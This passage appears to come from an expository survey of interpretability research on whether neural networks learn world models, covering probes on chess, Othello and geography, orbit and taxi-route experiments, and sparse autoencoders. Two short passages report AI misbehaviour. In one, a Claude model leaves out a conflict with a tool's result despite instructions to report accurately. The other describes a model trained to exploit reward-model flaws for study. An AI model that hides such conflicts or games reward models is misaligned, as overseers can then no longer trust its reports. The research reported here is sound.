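Random games are artificial data, and the same methods had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on about 130,000 human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this was too few games. Chess offers far more, so Karvonen trained a 50-million-parameter transformer on 16 million games from the website Lichess, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible contents each square held with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

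For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, without changing the written record of the game. After the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with about 41% without the edit. The edit also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct.

Chess games between people also depend on the players' skill, a hidden variable that random Othello games lack. The move record doesn't include it, but strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating skill helps predict the next move. Karvonen's probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

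The model also uses this estimate. Karvonen had it play the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, starting from boards produced by 20 random moves. Adding a "high skill" direction to the model's activations raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The model may have been predicting weak players' moves because the random boards resembled their games. From the normal starting position, adding the direction raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%.

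More recent work on chess gives a reason to doubt that a model's predictions depend on the board that a probe reads. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a search for legal sequences of moves that lead a chess model to predict an illegal one. If the predictions depended on the probe's board, sequences chosen to mislead the probe should also have produced illegal moves, but this strategy worked poorly. Training the model and the probe together to improve the internal board hardly reduced the illegal moves. The probe's board also matched the true position better than the model's predictions did. Karvonen's deletions clearly did change the moves, but those were different models. Perhaps such models use the board alongside other cues, and the other cues fail under attack.

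### A map, or word association?

The exact state of a board game can be computed from its moves. Gurnee and Tegmark studied ordinary language, where it is less clear what counts as a representation of the world. Besides the 0.91 for places worldwide, the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.84 on the years in which historical figures died and 0.75 on the dates of news headlines, but only 0.36 on places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and were higher for larger models.

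Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the objection that the model might encode only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then give every place in France the average latitude of France, and every place in Kenya the average latitude of Kenya. The map would be in the probe, which learned it from the labels, rather than in the model.

To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to place a missing country in roughly the right direction but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents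 space. They also found single neurons that track place or time. Fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed which decade a 7-billion-parameter model gave for a song, film or book.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a broader form of the objection on the same places. Text about neighbouring places tends to use similar words about languages, institutions and weather, so a record of which words occur together might be enough. Static word vectors provide such a record by giving each word one fixed list of numbers that summarises which words appear near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors for the words in each place name, without running the name through a network, and fitted the same kind of probe to the averages.

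| What the probe reads | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| One static vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Llama 2 is clearly more precise. But guessing the average position of a place's true country would give an R² of about 0.96, which is higher than any of these, so a high R² requires little more than getting the country right. Within countries, Llama 2's guesses correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude), and GloVe's hardly at all (0.06). When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing that continent's average.

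One of Barenholtz's tests gives more support to the idea that language models represent a map of the world. Removing everything in Llama 2's activations that was linearly related to the country destroyed the probe's overall accuracy. Yet a new probe on what remained could still order places within countries, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These correlations are too weak for an accurate map, but country labels alone could not produce them. The comparison with Wikipedia vectors also puts the language models at a slight disadvantage, since each vector already belongs to the right place, whereas a language model has to infer which place a name refers to. Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding can't establish that language models have world models, not that they lack them.

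The contrast between maps and word associations may be less sharp than it sounds. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) observes that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places. It proves that, in simple word-vector models, this is enough to arrange places on a curved sheet. The same reasoning puts repeating times on a circle and historical dates along an open curve, and larger language models show similar shapes. So a model that learns word associations also learns some geography, because geography influenced the associations. The objection still matters for how much work microscope AI takes, since word vectors take far less work to train and read than a large language model.

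### Curves and working variables in larger models

The Othello and Llama 2 results encouraged the idea that models encode each property along a straight direction, but work on larger models has complicated this. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens as arbitrary numbers that don't indicate their length. To predict a break, it has to track how many characters the line already contains and how wide the lines are, and work out whether the next word will fit.

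When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions. A linear probe also read the count with an R² of 0.985, which would normally suggest that the count increases along a single direction. The researchers argue that the curve is an efficient compromise, because neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart along one straight line, and a separate direction for each count would use too much of the network's capacity.

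Removing the six dimensions made the model worse at predicting line breaks but affected little else. Replacing the activations with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. So the model uses the count, though a probe alone would have given the wrong idea of how the model represents it. The researchers had started with probes but made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They got further with features that a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder had found without labels.

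The shape of a representation also matters for interventions. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model's representation of a bell curve of numbers follows a curved path as the mean changes. Pushing the activations in a straight line towards a higher mean took them off the path and made the predicted numbers too spread out. Moving them along the path shifted the mean and kept the spread about right. A failed intervention along a straight line may therefore only show that the path was curved. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the claim that language models encode all features as linear directions is "almost certainly false", though directions approximate many features well.

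Models also form intermediate variables that appear in neither the question nor the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

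Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more abstract variables in Llama-3-70B, using stories about what characters believe. Suppose Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The correct answer to what Carla believes her container holds is coffee. The researchers hypothesized that the model first identifies the drink by its order of mention (here, second) and only later retrieves the word.

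Prakash and colleagues ran the model on another story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the correct answer, tea, was the first drink mentioned. Then they copied activations from the end of that run into the original one. Copying from layers after 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story. Beer is not the correct answer to either question, so the copied activations must have carried something like "the first drink" rather than a particular word. They tested only stories that the model answered correctly, but they report the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and in Llama-3.1-405B, which is several times larger than the model in this experiment.

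In July 2026, Anthropic extended this kind of evidence to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers used a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. In the middle layers, these words were often in neither the input nor the output. For example, the list included "halfway" while the model counted to five, and words about a protein's biological function when it read the protein's raw sequence. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input but struggled with more complex reasoning, which shows that a model can encode and use things it does not state.

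### Present, used, and not already in the text

"The model represents X" can mean that the information is present in the activations, or that the model uses it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that probes mainly support the first claim and interventions the second. Information can be present without the model using it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), probes at every layer perfectly separated legal game boards from boards that no legal game could reach, yet the models still proposed moves on the impossible boards. The models had not been trained to flag such boards, and piece counts alone partly distinguished them from legal ones.

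For learning about the world, a third claim matters as well, which is that the information wasn't already explicit in the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring this by comparing each probe with a floor, the score that a simple method can reach from surface features of the input, such as short runs of letters. The comparison also needs a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

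$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg applied this to several well-known results. The scores below are R² for places and accuracy for everything else, and the ceiling is 1.

| What the probe reads | Probe score | Floor | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide (Llama 2, 70 billion parameters) | 0.91 | 0.61 | 77% |
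| Places in New York City (same model) | 0.36 | 0.33 | none beyond the margin of error |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.74 | 0.80 | below the floor |
| Othello squares as mine, yours or empty (linear probe) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |
| Whether a statement is true, after training on number comparisons and testing on translations | 0.97 | 0.49 | 94% |
| A chatbot user's age, gender, education or social status | 0.94–0.98 | 0.92–0.98 | none beyond the margin of error |

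The Othello floor comes from a method that records who placed each disc but never flips any, so the 92% mostly reflects the flipping. The New York names often contain boroughs or street numbers, which reveal the location. The conversations with chatbot users were role-played to reveal the users' attributes, so they can't show whether the model represents those attributes.

Ruling out the obvious words isn't always enough, because the rest of the vocabulary can still reveal the emotion. Barenholtz looked at stories written under instructions never to name the emotion a character was feeling, a precaution that Anthropic researchers had used when probing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for emotions. Averaged word vectors still picked the right one of twelve emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. This result doesn't undermine the Anthropic experiments in which changing the emotion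 representations changed the model's behaviour, since word vectors can't serve as a comparison for those experiments.

Garg's floor accounts only for the input, but the training text may have stated the property outright. Encyclopedia articles often give a place's coordinates, so Llama 2's training text may well have included many of them. Player skill is a clearer example, because Karvonen's model was trained only on moves and had to infer skill from them. But Karvonen could train the skill probe only because Lichess had already recorded the players' ratings.

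## When does an accurate predictor fail to learn the mechanism?

Models trained on games and text can encode the state of a board, a player's skill or a rough map of the world, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that they will. Training lowers a model's error on the data it sees, and models with very different internals can reach the same low error. Some may match the mechanism, the process that generates the data, while others capture only regularities in the data. Researchers can tell them apart by testing them under changed conditions or examining their internals.

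### Many models fit the same data

The usual example is the motion of the planets. The sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the planets' positions in the sky. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes a hypothetical neural network trained on these records. The network could fit one smooth curve to a planet's longitude over time and another to its latitude, without representing anything in space. Johannes Kepler derived the same positions from a geometric model in which each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

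A planet follows nearly the same path on every orbit, so anyone who knows the shape of the path can predict the planet's position without any notion of force. Kepler's model and Newton's differ in cases that the records don't contain. For example, only Newton's can be used to work out how the orbits would change if the sun lost half its mass. Even a false theory can predict well. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which predicted planetary positions accurately.

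*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) quotes Ilya Sutskever's view that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The paper objects that a compressed version of Brahe's data would only state more concisely what Brahe already understood.

The theory of belief states partly supports Sutskever's claim, because a perfect predictor has to track the hidden state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) proves a similar result for systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model that allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible history has recovered the system completely. But a model can be very nearly right about the next step and still encode nothing about the state. The paper's example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players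 drop discs until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, yet its prediction is a legal move in more than 99% of states. The board affects which moves are legal only once a column fills up, so training does very little to make a model track it before then.

Training may still favour some of the equally accurate models over others. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that the randomness in standard training pushes certain simplified networks, with only linear layers, towards the same representation up to rotation and scaling. This holds even if their architectures and the form of their input differ. But practical networks aren't linear. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) also notes that two representations can be equivalent on observed data yet lead to different predictions about interventions.

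Serre and Pavlick discuss Centaur, a foundation model trained to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. It predicts new participants' choices better than classical cognitive models do. But in some cases it remained accurate when researchers withheld the task information, apparently by using patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. People don't make decisions that way, so someone studying Centaur's internals might learn about patterns in choice sequences rather than how people decide.

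### A street map from taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested how much of a city's layout a model learns from directions. They took the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes on a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained shortest routes, another contained routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on each set to predict the next direction.

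By the usual measures, all three models did very well. Given new pairs of origin and destination, they produced drivable routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-route model produced the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes identified the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy.

A driver has the same options after taking either of two routes to the same intersection, if the destination is also the same. The model trained on shortest routes treated such pairs alike only 10% of the time, and the model trained on random walks did so 50% of the time.

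The researchers then tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise fit. The map included streets that ran east although the model labelled them north-west, and streets that would have needed flyovers. Random errors don't explain these streets, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the algorithm produced a map much closer to the real one.

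They also introduced detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
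| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The models trained on shortest routes had been given hardly any examples of recovering from a wrong turn, and they failed almost completely when one step in ten was a detour. A probe could still read the current intersection from them on ordinary routes, which suggests that a probe's accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence of a usable map. A model can evidently navigate better than a map drawn from its mistakes would suggest, since the garbled map came from the random-walk model, which handled detours very well.

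### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took the planetary example literally and trained a model on orbits. They tested it with a method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner with only a little data has to fill in the rest somehow, and its inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to fill in. Despite the name, this method does not read activations. It has four steps:

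1. Choose a candidate description of the state of the world, such as the positions, velocities and masses of the planets.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs with what the candidate state would allow.

If there are finitely many states and every output is 0 or 1, two quantities summarise the comparison:

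$$\text{respects state} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid s(x) = s(x')\big),$$

$$\text{distinguishes state} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid s(x) \neq s(x')\big).$$

Here m_D(x) is the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and s(x) is the true state. Both quantities are needed because a model that gave every input the same prediction would respect the state perfectly but never distinguish one state from another. For planets, where the state is continuous, the researchers instead compared the model with one that had direct access to the true state.

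A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions of planets from 10 million simulated sequences. Each sequence recorded the positions of up to ten planets orbiting a sun, at weekly or six-monthly intervals. On new solar systems, the model's R² was above 0.9999, and it could continue orbits accurately for a long time.

The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 small datasets. Each dataset had 100 examples, whose outputs were a simple function of the Newtonian state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

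A more direct test used force. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the true gravitational force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. A simple nearest-neighbour method that had access to the true state did well with the same amount of data. They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force across thousands of systems, and applied symbolic regression to the predictions. Symbolic regression is a search through possible formulas for one that fits a set of numbers. The correct answer was

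$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)) \quad \text{and} \quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance at all. Symbolic regression has to return some formula, so odd formulas that change from sample to sample mostly show that the predictions followed no simple law, not that the network had stored one of these. For the model with access to the true state, the same search found Newton's law every time.

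The test may have been unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which the orbits alone can't reveal. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its orbit. The researchers partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay the same within a system, so the model only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still returned a wrong law, in which the force fell off exponentially with distance.

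The method tests how a model learns a new task, rather than what someone could read from its activations. This limitation matters more for microscope AI, because a model could encode the force and still fail to use it when fine-tuned on a few examples.

### Three changes that made force appear

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model's input didn't encode which positions were close together. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, with its own list of initially random numbers. The model had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned lists with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without a precise representation of distance, the model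 was unlikely to represent a force that depends on it.

Experiments on a simpler dataset of one-dimensional waves suggested that more data would help only slowly. For D training tokens and V bins, the unexplained part of the variation was roughly

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

so doubling the number of bins did slightly more harm than doubling the data did good. At larger scales the benefit of more data became smaller still.

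Liu and colleagues made three changes:

- They gave the network continuous coordinates instead of tokens, so that nearby positions were similar from the start.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up as the network continued an orbit, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.
- They reduced the number of past positions that the network could use from 100 to two.

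The first two changes improved the predictions but did not produce a clear representation of force. With 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two past positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (0.9).

Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

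$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{\|\mathbf{r}_t\|^3},$$

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. Two points don't determine the shape of an ellipse, so a network that sees only two can't simply continue a curve. Computing the pull is a natural way for it to predict the next position.

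The earlier failure came partly from how the positions were encoded and partly from the long history available to the model, so it doesn't show that transformers are unable to represent gravity. The two results aren't strictly comparable, though. Liu and colleagues used one planet at a time, a single time interval and the same solar mass throughout, which makes the force a function of position alone. They also looked for force with linear probes rather than by fine-tuning. The network never produced Newton's equation, and they acknowledge that finding the force this way required knowing what to look for.

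The network with the long history still learned that planets move on ellipses, which is knowledge in the sense used here, and a person could in principle have read it from the network. But this network also predicted better than the one that represented force, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than computing a force from two. Someone choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the network that represented the mechanism less clearly.

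### A collection of local rules

Othello-GPT seemed to have learned the mechanism by predicting moves, since editing the board state in its activations changed its moves to match. In 2024, interpretability researchers including Karvonen studied how the network computes the board state. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites their conclusion that it uses a large collection of local rules. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent.

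A person would state a single rule for flipping discs that applies to any line in any direction. The network's rule covers only part of one row and doesn't check the colours of the discs, so it presumably gives the right answer only when combined with other rules.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues found a related limitation when they fine-tuned an Othello move predictor to output the whole board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still had the same legal moves as the true board. They describe such models as recovering "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal next. On the inductive bias probe, a transformer trained on Othello scored about the same as an untrained one for respecting the state (0.70 against 0.71) and lower for distinguishing between states (0.62 against 0.84).

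This is hard to reconcile with linear probes that read discs with more than 99% accuracy, unless the network contains the information but doesn't rely on it when learning a new task. If the network did learn local rules, they must also work together well. In the earlier tests by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, the model trained on synthetic games predicted similar continuations for openings that lead to the same board, and it played almost perfectly after forced detours. An 8-by-8 board has a limited number of lines, so enough local rules could cover nearly all of them. The difficulty would then be mostly for the person reading the network, who would find a long list of special cases and still have to notice that they are all instances of one rule.

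### The same picture from two networks

Kumar and colleagues make a broader argument with networks that each produce a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel shows everything it does. Each neuron's activation across all the pixels is also a picture, which makes the internals unusually easy to inspect.

One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the networks that drew the chosen pictures. Kumar and colleagues took an equivalent network, replaced its parameters with random ones, and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps to reduce error. The trained network's skull looked the same as the original.

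The Picbreeder network represented left-right symmetry in its early layers and used separate neurons for features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network showed no symmetry until the output layer, after twelve layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single parameter in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

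Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, including perhaps in large language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether it has a single method for counting or just more special cases.

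The taxi models failed when researchers took them off familiar routes. But the two skull networks produce the same picture, pixel for pixel, so no test of that output could tell them apart. If large models resemble the second network, that is a serious problem for anyone hoping to learn from their internals, because the regularity visible in their output isn't represented as one thing inside.

It's unclear how far findings from a network that draws one picture apply to language models. The network trained to draw a skull had only one example, so its training did little to favor representing what skulls have in common. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but think it might instead produce more fractured pieces. They also checked whether the features look orderly along different directions in the activations, but found similar disorder.

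In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under the right conditions. They repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest, in one case reducing 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. To measure this, they changed one weight at a time and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks reduced to the same size by three standard methods scored zero, while theirs always scored above zero. The score peaked at a number of layers that differed between pictures, and fell quickly with more or fewer layers.

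### Data, architecture and objective

The clearest pattern in these results is that models learn less of the mechanism when they are trained on skilled behavior. The taxi model trained on random walks recovered far more of the street network than those trained on efficient routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found the same in Othello. Their model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced it to make moves other than its top predictions, although it was about as accurate on ordinary tests as the model trained on synthetic games. Good players and sensible drivers avoid most of the situations that would show how the system works. Scientific data often have a similar gap. For example, measurements of single cells can show which genes are active together without showing which genes control which, and experiments are one way to find out.

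*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak et al., 2026) suggests that coverage could also explain the mixed evidence from language models. These models represent some common subjects, such as days of the week and colours, in regular shapes. Yet GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when prompts were changed in ways that didn't affect their meaning. Models may represent well-covered topics in an orderly way but have fractured representations of rare ones. If so, a model's internals would be hardest to learn from at the edge of what people already know, where discoveries would be most valuable.

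The evidence on architecture is less consistent. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also trained models on a marker that moves left or right along a line of up to five positions. In the inductive bias probe, transformers did worse than networks that carry a running summary of the past. With five positions, an LSTM, which is one such network, scored 0.78 for respecting the state, and a transformer scored 0.48. This fits the finding that a shorter history led to a clearer representation of force. But the LSTM had no advantage in Othello, so restricting access to the past isn't a general solution.

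Kumar and colleagues suspect that optimising towards a fixed target is part of the problem. Other researchers had evolved networks directly towards Picbreeder images, without people choosing pictures along the way, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of Kumar's co-authors, kept gradient descent but changed the objective. They trained a second, small network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when these were hard to compress. In the best runs, the internal structure of a network that drew a butterfly became visibly more symmetrical, though results varied with the random starting point.

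Sheppard and colleagues also tried this on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with remainders. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the best version of the penalty, the typical network could solve new problems after 8,000 training steps rather than 98,000. This is good evidence that orderly activations can help a model generalise, at least on a problem with only 9,312 possible questions. They have not yet tried it on large language models.

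Most of these improvements came from researchers who already knew the mechanism and could check whether a change brought the model closer to it. Liu and colleagues tried a history of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation. Someone studying an unknown process could try several lengths of history and inspect each network, but would need a criterion other than prediction error to choose among them, since in this case prediction error was lowest with the longest history.

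## Which tools recover what a model has learned, and how do they work?

A probe needs a named property and labelled examples, so it can't reveal something nobody has thought of. Other tools can, but they differ in how much interpretation they require. A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, but people then have to decide what each feature stands for. Anthropic's Jacobian lens returns words. The newest tools return whole sentences, which are the easiest output to read but also the most likely to contain made-up claims.

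### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can look for unnamed properties by examining neurons one at a time. This worked for the sentiment neuron, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. On a scale where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. Such overlaps do little harm if only a few features are active at once, which is plausible for language because any one passage is about very few of the things people write about.

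A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping features. It is a second network, which researchers train on a large collection of activations from the model they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of codes f, one for each feature in a learned dictionary. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the codes:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

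ReLU is a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, usually fixed at length one. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to minimise

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the codes, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

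Suppose the activations have two dimensions, and the dictionary contains three directions of length one, d₁, d₂ and d₃, at 120 degrees to each other, so any two have an overlap of −0.5. The encoder and decoder both use these directions, with no bias. Each code is then the overlap between the activation and one direction, or zero if that overlap is negative.

| Activation | Overlaps with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Codes | Rebuilt activation |
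|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2d₁, which is exact |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, which is half the right size |

The rectifier removes the interference in the first case. In the second, the autoencoder identifies the right two features but gets their strengths wrong, because each direction reduces the other's overlap by half a unit.

Real training reduces such errors by learning the encoder's weights separately from the decoder's. The encoder could learn a first code that ignores d₂ and a second that ignores d₁. It would then rebuild d₁ + d₂ exactly and still get each direction right on its own, but it would do worse on d₁ + d₃. Without a bias, no encoder of this kind gets every direction alone and every pair right, so training mostly reduces errors on combinations that are common in the data. Training can also give a common combination its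 own feature. Biases act as thresholds that remove small codes caused by overlap with unrelated features. The penalty adds another error because it shrinks every code slightly. With λ at 0.2, the best code for 2d₁ is 1.9 rather than 2.

For each activation, the autoencoder returns a few active features and their strengths. People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. To test the dictionary as a whole, researchers measure how accurately it rebuilds activations and whether the model still predicts well when they substitute the rebuilt versions. To test their interpretation of a feature, they raise or lower its strength and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

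A sparse autoencoder can miss concepts that are rare in its training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. An autoencoder trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for flaws in reward models, the concept that connected the Claude model's odd habits.

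### Tracing a computation

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. To study that computation, researchers use transcoders. A transcoder has the same structure and the same penalty on its codes, but it predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input instead of rebuilding its own input. Researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder and follow the computation through its features.

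The other main part of a transformer is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. Researchers record how attention moved information for one particular input and hold that pattern fixed. The path from one feature to a later one is then linear, so the contribution of feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \; e_t^{\top} P\, d_s,$$

where f_s is the strength of the earlier feature, d_s its decoder direction, P the fixed path between the two, and e_t the encoder direction of the later feature. If the earlier feature has strength 2 and the rest of the product is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. An attribution graph draws the largest contributions as arrows, from the input through the features to one particular output.

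Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to explain an odd answer from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the problem, before it called the tool. These features contributed more to the final answer than a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The model had apparently done the calculation itself and relied on its own result.

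A graph covers one output on one input, and someone still has to interpret its features. It can't show why attention moved information as it did, because the method takes that as given. It also leaves out whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The transcoder might match the neurons' output through a different computation, so researchers test a graph by changing features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this by swapping out the features for Texas in the question about Dallas.

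### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which listed words such as "halfway" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, improves on an older tool, the logit lens. It uses the model's own vocabulary, so researchers don't need to name features. A language model produces its output by multiplying its final activations by a matrix, W_U, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to an earlier layer's activations as if that layer were the last. This works fairly well near the end of the network but poorly in earlier layers, which encode information differently.

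*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the Jacobian lens first translates the earlier layer into the terms of the last one. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes very slightly. For layer ℓ, the Anthropic researchers calculated

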